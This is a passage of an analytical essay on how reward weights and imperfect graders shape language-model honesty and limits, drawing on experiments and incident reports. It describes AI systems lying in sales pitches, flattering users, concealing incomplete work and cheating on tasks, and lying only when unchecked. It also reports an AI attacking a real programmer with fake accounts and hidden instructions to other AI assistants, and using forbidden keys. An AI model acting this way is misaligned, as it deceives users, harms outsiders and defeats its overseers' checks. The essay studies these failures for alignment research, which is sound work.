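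El and Zou repeated the experiments with simulated customers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The share of Llama's pitches that were misleading rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, which is more convincing than the original result. Qwen won 57.8% of its contests, its best result in sales, with hardly any more misrepresentation than before. It evidently found honest ways to sell, as the optimistic intuition would predict. With this audience, invented figures in campaign statements did not increase on average. Real people chose the trained Llama model's pitches from the original experiment 56.2% of the time, so the simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what sells.

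Even with no penalty for lying, more than 96% of the sales pitches remained free of detected misrepresentation. The training was very mild, however, so this result offers only limited reassurance. Suppose 2% of pitches contain a lie and a lie *always* beats an honest pitch. When customers choose between two pitches, just under 4% of the winners will contain a lie. The experiment had only one round of training, so a model that learned to copy the winners would lie at most twice as often afterwards. Repeated rounds could keep multiplying the rate for as long as lies sold better, because under the covariance law nothing opposes the increase when the penalty for lying has zero weight.

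Qwen invented figures more than twice as often after both versions of the training. This suggests that the model learned something broader than the selected examples, perhaps a general tendency to add specific details. The instruction to be truthful may have held the rate down, but because it appeared in every prompt, the experiment can't show by how much.

### Small amounts of alignment data

A developer who can't score honesty reliably may still have some examples of honest behaviour. In *Selective Generalization* (2025), Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues tested how well a small set of good examples protects a model during training on something else. They varied the weight on those examples, but they used supervised training, where the model imitates given answers, rather than reinforcement learning.

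In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Earlier research had found that narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly in general. The researchers wanted the model to learn the bad advice without changing its behaviour on other subjects. This artificial goal stands in for cases where a developer wants a model to have a skill in one setting and nowhere else. To protect the model's general behaviour, the researchers had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

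Mixing these examples into the training data did not help, and general behaviour became slightly worse. Giving them more weight improved general behaviour, but the model learned less of the task. A KL penalty gave a better trade-off. Unlike the usual version, it applied only to the 300 or so example prompts. *Direct preference optimisation*, which trains on pairs of good and bad answers, did about as well.

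The examples mattered as much as the method. A larger and more varied set of safety examples worked better than the original 300 when the researchers simply mixed it in. The model had learned to answer the original example prompts well without applying the lesson elsewhere. This supports the earlier point about rare violations, that a higher weight can't supply information missing from the data.

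In a second experiment, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, another small model, to find greatest common divisors. In some of the training conversations, a user proposed an answer, which was always correct, and asked the model to confirm it. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also became more likely to agree with users who were wrong, including about medicine and capital cities. No training example had rewarded agreement with a mistake, but none had required the model to disagree either.

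The researchers tried to prevent this with examples of the model correcting users about capital cities. The best result came from removing the part of each task update that pointed along the gradient for those examples, a technique related to methods for resolving gradient conflicts. The KL penalty was also promising, but results varied widely across six runs. Preventing the model from agreeing with wrong answers about common divisors required examples of corrections on that subject, as corrections on more distant subjects did not work.

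The developer of the sales assistant could apply a KL penalty in the same way to a few hundred conversations in which the original model was candid about faulty kettles. The penalty would keep those answers candid without a grader that can detect lies. It would be much less effective in conversations about products unlike kettles.

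## What AI companies' training reports and incidents show

AI companies train larger models than most researchers can, and they combine many more rewards. They almost never publish how they weight those rewards, so outsiders usually have to infer it from the finished model's behavior.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains on several reward signals, for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The signals and their "relative weighting" shape how the model behaves.

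OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. The company believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also says that users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The break-even rule may explain how the changes could still encourage flattery when combined. Suppose the primary reward takes 0.25 points off a flattering answer, and each of three changes adds 0.1 points. Any two changes still leave the answer with a net loss of 0.05 points, but all three give it a net gain of 0.05, so training starts to favour flattery.

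Normalisation could also have contributed. If OpenAI divides the combined reward by its standard deviation, as GRPO does, adding a new reward can reduce the effective weight of the existing ones. A new reward that varies as much as the primary one, and independently of it, would reduce the primary reward's effective weight by 29%, even with its coefficient unchanged. OpenAI doesn't say whether it normalises rewards this way, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment.

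In this case the *main* reward protected the limit, and a secondary reward helped to break it. That is closer to Lu and Jiang's experiments, in which brevity displaced accuracy, than to a strong task reward outweighing a weak penalty.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve a release measured flattery. It also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it had just added to the reward, so a model that had learned to please people would probably do well whether or not it flattered them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

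The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems such as deception block a release even when the metrics look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also promised changes to training. Restoring the old model undid every change at once, so the recovery doesn't show which one caused the flattery.

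### DeepSeek's language reward

The Chinese company DeepSeek had more success with a secondary reward. Its first reasoning model, R1-Zero, learned from two equally weighted rewards, one for correct answers and one for using the required format. The model reasoned well but sometimes mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that, for the next model, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language.

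DeepSeek tested this reward by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more as training went on, while with it the model's language consistency held steady. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

This is good evidence that a secondary reward can enforce a limit, but the weight wasn't small. DeepSeek added the language reward directly to the others, so an answer with a fifth of its words in the wrong language lost 0.2 points. If a correct answer earns 1 point, mixing languages to that extent increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 20 percentage points. The small loss in performance suggests that mixing languages helped accuracy far less than that. The limit was also easy to check, since a program can count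 the wrong-language words in every answer.

Removing a similar reward from another model had a more drastic effect. *Think Natively* (2025) reports that accuracy rose, but the model answered every question in English, whatever language the user wrote in.

*Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that the released DeepSeek-R1 still mixed languages, despite DeepSeek's reward for avoiding this. It also found that models answered questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese better when they had to reason in Latin or Chinese script. Switching languages therefore probably helps more on those questions, and a reward weight large enough to prevent it on English questions may be too small for Hindi ones.

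DeepSeek handled safety differently. It assigned each general prompt to either a helpfulness set or a safety set, and scored the answer only with the reward for that set. The other reward had a weight of zero, so no number *w* set how much harm counted against usefulness in the same answer. If the sales assistant's developer did this, the assistant would practise selling in some conversations and honesty in others, and might never have to choose between them in training.

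DeepSeek also used general prompts only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer training on learned graders could lead the model to exploit the graders' mistakes. The KL penalty may have offered little extra protection, since in the first stage DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. The penalty therefore slowed the model's drift without keeping it close to its original behavior.

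### Replaying an attack on a real programmer

The most detailed evidence about a recent model comes from a hacking exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but it went outside the exercise. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that no real-world harm resulted. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

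During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model would have stopped the attack if it had understood the situation better. On long tasks, software periodically condenses the model's earlier work into a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words with neutral ones. They then added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 continued from there, with a simulator in place of the internet. The researchers ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification, and separately asked the model about the maintainer and the rules.

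Adding about four clarifications was enough for Mythos 5 to answer, more often than not, that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. Even with all 16, however, it continued the attack in every trial. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three trials in 25.

So a direct ban had a large effect, while facts that should have led the model to the same conclusion had none. Training that checked obedience to instructions more thoroughly than harm to outsiders could produce this pattern, but the replays can't show whether Anthropic trained the model that way.

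Five other models frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their behavior was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5.

Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although many human programmers keep such a file for their AI assistants. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported continuing the attack. The researchers suggest that training may have favoured reasoning that reaches whatever conclusion lets the task go ahead, but they had no information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

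### The same limit in a hundred scenarios

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting route through an outsider's software. They recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to the outsider. When a model did not try, they recorded the main reason it gave in its chain of thought.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason otherwise |
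|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

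GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because the attack looked too difficult. Its successors GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra attacked more often, as the break-even rule predicts when a model gets better at breaking a limit and the penalty stays the same. The comparison is uncertain because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the penalty changed, and because GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

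Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, but the newer ones also suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may not behave well when it doesn't suspect one. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

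### Overselling on hard tasks

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, describes less dramatic failures, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On long or difficult tasks, the models often stopped early, reported success and played down what they had left out. On some kinds of task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Models also sometimes used passwords or keys they weren't supposed to use, deleted files or crossed security boundaries to finish a job. Anthropic calls this "overeagerness", and Greenblatt saw it much less often than he saw models oversell their work.

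In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program ran tasks in parallel. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they tested had not changed, and the model described the result as an "additive approach". When Greenblatt asked whether it had made the conversion, it said no. As in the AISI replays, the model answered a direct question correctly but had not acted accordingly during the task.

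Greenblatt's best guess is that the cause is how companies grade work that is hard to check. A simple example shows how strongly such grading can reward concealment. Suppose a report that looks complete earns 1 point and one that admits a gap earns 0.5. The grader notices a hidden gap one time in five, and then gives 0.5 minus a penalty *w*. Hiding the gap earns 0.9 − 0.2*w* on average, so admitting it scores higher only if *w* is above 2, twice the value of the whole task. A developer could therefore set a penalty that looks very heavy and still train a model to conceal gaps.

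These are one person's observations, and Greenblatt acknowledges that he gives models unusually hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for unusually long periods. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the particular problems he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected similar ones to persist in work that human experts find very hard to judge.

Anthropic's own assessment is more favourable. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a later model than the ones Greenblatt used, Anthropic says the model appears to be the best-aligned it had released but could still take "concerning actions to work around obstacles to task success". Greenblatt doubts that the improvement is large for work like his, noting that the model still cheated on about 20% of impossible tasks after clear instructions not to. Both could be right, since a model can behave better on typical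 tasks and still fail often on the hardest ones.

### Other causes of the same behaviour

A low weight on honesty or on avoiding harm to outsiders could have produced much of this behaviour, but so could a grader that missed violations. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a different incident, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A grader could miss violations during training for the same reason.

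Training may also have included too few chances to break the limit. In most hacking exercises, every target is presumably part of the exercise, so a model that assumes its targets are simulated will nearly always be right. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's safety training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long tasks.

The test conditions were unusual as well. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off. In September 2026 Anthropic examined four similar incidents in which Claude had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. The company considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged, and found no other case as severe. This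 is somewhat reassuring, but Greenblatt found that AI reviewers often miss cheating when another model's write-up explains it away.

Confusion about what was real explains the AISI incident less well. In August, UK AISI could not say when the model had understood that it was acting in the real world. The October replays gave Mythos 5 much clearer facts, and it attacked anyway. However, each replay began partway through a plan to attack, and the tools were simulated.

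Similar incidents have occurred at several companies, so one developer's poor choice of weight is a less likely explanation. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that companies have "multibillion-dollar incentives" to prevent this behaviour and still can't. But the companies may all be making the same mistake, such as grading whether a system completes its task much more reliably than how it behaves along the way.

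To find out whether a low weight was responsible, a company could train the same model several times and change only *w*. Raising *w* should reduce the attacks if the weight was too low, but should change very little if the grader missed the attacks or training never gave the model a chance to make one. DeepSeek's comparison of training with and without the language reward comes closest to such a test, but it concerns a limit that is easy to check.

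## Whether a constraint obeyed in training is obeyed elsewhere

Even if a company found a value of *w* that stopped its assistant lying in training, it would have measured honesty only in conversations its grader scored. After release, nobody scores the assistant's conversations with customers, so its honesty there depends on what it learned from the penalties. It could have learned to avoid misleading people, or only to avoid lies the grader would detect.

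### When the grader misses violations

If the grader notices a lie with probability *q* and applies a penalty of *w* when it does, lying lowers the average reward only if *q* × *w* exceeds the gain from the lie. With *w* = 1 and *q* = 0.1, a lie that gains 0.3 still raises the average reward, and *w* would have to be above 3 to change that.

Economists use the same calculation for crime. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, an expected punishment of $100. The calculation is approximate for people, whose attitudes to risk differ, but exact for a policy that maximises average reward. Stigler adds that convicting innocent people weakens deterrence. If the grader also flags 5% of honest conversations, lying raises the chance of a penalty only from 5% to 10%, so the weight has to exceed 6 to deter lying.

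A large enough *w* therefore solves the problem if the assistant can't predict which lies the grader will notice. Now suppose the grader checks one conversation in ten and catches every lie in it, and the assistant can tell from a conversation whether it will be checked. The table compares each policy's reward per conversation with that of honesty.

| Policy | *w* = 1 | *w* = 3.5 | *w* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
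| Always lie | +0.20 | −0.05 | −9.70 |
| Lie only when unchecked | +0.27 | +0.27 | +0.27 |

The second policy is never penalized, so no weight can discourage it. Its recorded violation rate is zero, the same as for a perfectly honest assistant. An assistant that can only guess whether it will be checked lies when its estimated chance of a check is below the gain divided by *w*, which is 6% at *w* = 5.

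This calculation gives the best policy, which training may not find. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) reports that training with a lie detector can produce either honesty or evasion, depending partly on how many lies the detector catches and how strongly a KL penalty keeps the model close to an honest reference model. A developer can also remove the cue by waiting until conversations end and then randomly selecting which ones to check. This addresses gaps in when the grader checks, but not kinds of lie that it never recognises.

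Byrnes (2025), in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, argues that imperfect detection shapes an AI's motives as well as its behavior. A penalty for lying is also a penalty for getting caught lying, and the AI can't tell which the developer meant. Following the rule "don't lie" sometimes means missing reward that an undetected lie would have earned. Byrnes therefore expects the AI to end up with the motive "don't lie unless you can get away with it", which avoids that loss, even though it is more complicated. Game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

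One possible remedy is to stage tempting opportunities to misbehave and penalise the AI for taking them. Byrnes compares this to punishing a prisoner for several failed escapes. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner will still leave, because the punishments taught them which attempts fail but didn't make them enjoy prison.

The comparison assumes that the model already wants to lie, as the prisoner wanted to leave before anyone punished him. A language model that starts out mostly honest may have no such wish, and if early penalties make its lies very rare, training will have few undetected ones to reinforce. Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems that learn as the brain does and get most of their competence from reinforcement learning. He accepts that ordinary training on human feedback hasn't had this result, because its updates are weak and most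 of the model's abilities come from earlier training on text. But he thinks much heavier reinforcement learning could dilute the good behaviour models learn from text.

A developer could test Byrnes's argument by training a model on staged temptations and then giving it chances to be dishonest when it says, if asked, that it is confident nobody could find out. If the model were as honest in those cases as it is under observation, the argument would be wrong about that model.

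### Limits that stick and limits that erode

Kokotajlo expects limits that reduce task reward to erode more easily than limits that don't. He made this forecast about Agent-3, a fictional AI in AI 2027.

An AI may keep a principle but change how it interprets it, so erosion need not look like disobedience. "Always be honest" doesn't specify whether white lies or misleading but true statements are allowed. A looser reading leaves more ways to finish tasks and please graders, so training may favour it. The sales assistant could come to sincerely understand honesty as never stating a falsehood, and still leave customers believing that a faulty kettle is safe.

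Kokotajlo's other example is a principle of acting in humanity's best interests. Suppose Agent-3 stops to consider whether its work serves those interests, and concludes that slower AI development would be better. If it complains, the developers will probably treat the complaint as a bug and train it away. Even if it doesn't complain, thinking about the question takes time away from its tasks. Training therefore favours the convenient belief that the company's work is good for humanity.

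The argument depends on a limit interfering with the task about as much in use as it did in training. A limit against threatening customers doesn't hinder an assistant that sells kettles, but it might hinder the same assistant a lot if the company later used it to collect debts. The assistant would have obeyed the limit throughout training without ever having a reason to break it. So the limits most likely to survive training may also be the ones whose survival gives a developer the least evidence about whether the assistant will obey them when they interfere with its task.

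The Craftax results fit the first half of the argument, since a small penalty removed the less valuable kills and left the most valuable ones. They don't show what happens outside training. A more direct test would train a system for a long time under two limits whose violations the grader detects equally well, where obeying only one of them reduces task reward. If obedience to both declined at the same rate, the lost task reward would not explain the decline.

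### Weighing a limit or applying it only in clear cases

If some concern for honesty does survive, Kokotajlo calls the result a *weighted compromise* when the AI balances its goals in every context, like a person who gives a tenth of their income to charity and spends time choosing where it goes. In an *if-else compromise*, which goal the AI pursues depends on the context. For example, someone absorbed in their career may hardly think about strangers, yet make a large sacrifice to save a child drowning in front of them.

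Companies can work the second way too. Kokotajlo imagines a company that does whatever its humanitarian mission obviously requires, but whenever the right course is debatable, it picks the most profitable option and finds a justification.

He and two of his co-authors on AI 2027 gave rough probabilities that each form would feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's goals. Both forms can be present, so the probabilities need not add up to 100%.

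| Forecaster | If-else compromise | Weighted compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 80% | 40% |
| Thomas Larsen | 90% | 90% |
| Eli Lifland | 80% | 80% |

These are guesses about a fictional system, and only Kokotajlo thinks one form is much more likely than the other. The distinction matters because *w* looks like an exchange rate, and only an AI that weighs its goals has anything like one. A sales assistant that weighs its goals might be honest about kettles but lie about houses, because selling a house is worth far more. An if-else assistant might admit a fault whenever a customer asks directly, however large the sale, but give slightly misleading answers for tiny gains whenever the question is vague.

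A developer could tell these apart by varying the value of the sale while keeping the question equally clear, then varying the question's clarity while keeping the value fixed. If lying rose steadily with the value, that would suggest the model weighs honesty against the sale. If lying jumped when the question became ambiguous, that would suggest the model follows a rule that covers only clear cases. The UK institute's replays look more like the second pattern, since an explicit ban stopped most of Mythos 5's attacks, while facts that implied the same conclusion stopped none.

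### Whether a model learns to seek reward

Both of Kokotajlo's forms assume that the AI has goals that involve the limit. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the common assumption that training an AI on a reward gives it the goal of getting that reward.

Turner is discussing training methods that adjust a policy directly, as do those in most of the earlier sections. In these methods, reward changes the network so that whatever produced the rewarded action becomes more likely. Turner writes that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". If a robot earns reward for putting rubbish in a bin, it was probably responding to rubbish and bins when it acted, so those responses get stronger. It had no thoughts about reward, so training didn't strengthen any. If the robot later learns that a button delivers the reward, it has no particular reason to press the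 button.

Turner disputes the common reply that training should produce reward-seekers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, Turner argues, but most people don't make that their aim. Training that selects for reward also selects for whatever goes along with it. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red things.

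On this view, setting *w* = 0.1 only affects the size of updates, and doesn't mean that the assistant will care about honesty a tenth as much as about a sale. The effect of those updates also depends on how often lies occur, what the network was computing when it lied, and how the method rescales rewards. A lightly penalised assistant could learn a firm habit of honesty that persists without a grader, or a narrow one, such as never misquoting a price.

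Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Turner's essay that trained policies probably don't purely optimise anything. But he argued that once a system understands its situation well, "do what I expect to earn reward" will tend to outperform "try to complete the task", so he expects gradient descent to favour it over time. He doesn't think the system must already be reasoning about reward for this to start, since GPT-3 began with random numbers and still learned to use the meanings of words. He also doubts that people are good evidence, because human minds involve more than reinforcement learning and many people do want grandchildren.

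Turner answered that a capable agent might steer its own training. If an agent likes raspberries and foresees that eating a blueberry would make it seek blueberries instead, it can avoid the blueberry however large the reward. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict this would normally take the larger reward.

Christiano's argument depends on the grader making mistakes that the model can predict. If only honest sales earned reward, a reward-seeker and an honest seller would do equally well, and training would favor neither. Each predictable mistake gives the reward-seeker an advantage.

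In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents described company leaders who prefer honesty and a grader that rewards finishing the task. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers then gave each copy programming tasks that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

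| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Both late copies came from the same run and had the same reward coefficients, but their honesty differed by 78 percentage points because they believed different things about the grader. No single weight on honesty could describe both copies. Christiano would expect the increase over training.

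Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably prefers reward to completing the task when it can't have both. The late copy that believed the grader was honest came close to this, giving up the task for reward 91% of the time. But the researchers suspect that documents about promises made every copy somewhat more honest, so the difference between copies is better evidence than one copy's figure alone.

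Other tests used trivial matters of programming style, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average, the versions of o3 sided with the grader more as training went on, while their choices between users, company leaders and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The measurements cover only programming tasks and don't show whether the model wants reward for its own sake. The researchers also caution that a model may seek reward in some settings and not in others. Christiano's view would be weakened if later runs with equally flawed graders showed no increase in siding with the grader. Turner's position would be hard to maintain if models kept following the grader in ordinary conversations quite unlike their training.

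Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, argue that the same training record can fit several kinds of AI. One seeks reward. Another behaves well because it wants to survive training and pursue some long-term goal later. A third has different motives for different situations, which may include a firm rule against lying. All three could earn the maximum reward in training and then act very differently after release. If the grader makes mistakes, an AI that wants what its developers intended earns slightly less than any of these. Training may still produce this AI, because real training stops well short of the maximum reward and leaves many of the model's earlier habits in place.

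Mallen and Shlegeris think a patchwork of separate habits is more likely when training uses only a few kinds of reward, since one habit can cover each kind, and that a general motive does better when new kinds keep appearing. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Turner also allows that a broad range of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward. A company that trains its sales assistant on thousands of unrelated tasks may therefore run a greater risk of reward-seeking than one that trains it only to sell.

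### Training desires too little or too much

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes (2025) treats the problem as how long reward should keep changing an AI's desires. He considers a brain-like AI with two learning processes, one that learns facts about the world and another that learns which plans to find appealing, by comparing them with the reward that follows.

If the second process runs for long enough, the AI's desires come to match the reward function, including its mistakes. An AI whose reward depends on human approval might then find it appealing to force people to approve. Byrnes calls this *over-sculpting*.

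Stopping the process sooner leaves desires that depend on accidents of training, such as which lessons came first, and on vague concepts that may not extend to new situations. Suppose the sales assistant has learned to dislike misleading people, and then has to negotiate with a customer's shopping software. It would have to decide whether giving a program a false deadline counts as misleading. A person could consult their moral feelings about the new case, but Byrnes doubts that an AI could, because it would have the concept without the feelings that shaped it. One commenter replied that current language models already reason sensibly about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from their training text. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by saying that the text is full of science fiction, so the cases are less unfamiliar than they look.

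One compromise is to stop training at the right moment, as Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule does. This works if the model learns good behaviour before it learns to exploit the grader. Byrnes doubts that learning happens in this order. "Don't get caught misleading people" may be easier to learn than "don't mislead people", because a customer's annoyance follows directly from getting caught. If so, even the first update pushes the model towards the wrong rule.

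A weakly weighted constraint could have both problems in the same run. The task reward keeps changing the assistant's desires about sales until they fit every quirk of the grader, while the few small penalties for lying leave only a rough idea of honesty. Raising *w* would strengthen that idea but also fit it more closely to the lies the grader catches.

Byrnes would prefer to pause the updates selectively. He thinks human compassion works this way, since people learn it from those who are present and don't unlearn it when they think about people who are absent. This depends on a clean separation between desires and behaviour, which Byrnes expects in a brain-like AI but acknowledges is fuzzy in today's language models. For these models, it would be useful to save versions throughout training and test each on lies that the grader can't detect. If those lies became rarer at first and returned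 only later, early stopping would be more promising than Byrnes thinks.

### The nearest unpenalised route

The remaining argument applies even if the grader catches every violation it was built to catch. When a penalty successfully blocks one plan, an AI may switch to the most similar plan that the penalty doesn't cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, calls this problem the *nearest unblocked strategy*. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates it with an AI whose goal is to make people happy. The AI plans to give them heroin, so its programmers add a penalty for that, and it turns to cocaine. They then penalise every drug it might administer, and it considers paying people to administer the drugs instead.

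Suppose the sales assistant gains 0.20 more reward from a false statement than from candour, and 0.18 more from a true but misleading one. The grader penalises only false statements. Any *w* above 0.02 makes the true but misleading statement the best option. Raising *w* further, even to 100, does not make the assistant candid, because the penalty never applies to misleading truths.

Arbital lists three conditions for the problem:

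- The AI searches for ways to reach a goal, so that blocking one leads it to another.
- The domain is too complicated for anyone to list every alternative. Noughts and crosses is simple enough to check completely, but the real world is not.
- The AI has no complete account of what the designers value, so it can't recognise a bad alternative as bad.

Christiano questioned the first condition in a comment there. He thought it unlikely that anyone would build a system to maximise one thing minus a list of improvised penalties, because the design looks hopeless for many reasons. But a reward of sales minus *w* per lie has that form, even if the network it trains isn't a maximiser. Training itself does some of the searching by reinforcing whichever pitches score well, though it can only reinforce pitches that the assistant sometimes produces, so it may never find a very different alternative.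 Some MACHIAVELLI agents deceived more when researchers steered them away from violence, which shows that substitution can occur without elaborate planning.

The third condition is the most doubtful for language models, which learn what "misleading" means from ordinary text. A penalty for false statements might therefore also reduce misleading truths, because much of the same network produces both. But a model can understand a concept without acting on it, and in this example the misleading truth still earns 0.18 more reward.

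Arbital recommends giving an AI a list of approved strategies instead of a growing list of banned ones. The sales assistant could be limited to statements from a checked product sheet, though this would reduce sales somewhat. A developer who prefers penalties can measure substitution by listing several close alternatives to lying, leaving them out of the grader, and counting how often each appears before and after training. If the alternatives decline along with the lies, the penalty has taught the AI to avoid more than the grader checked for.
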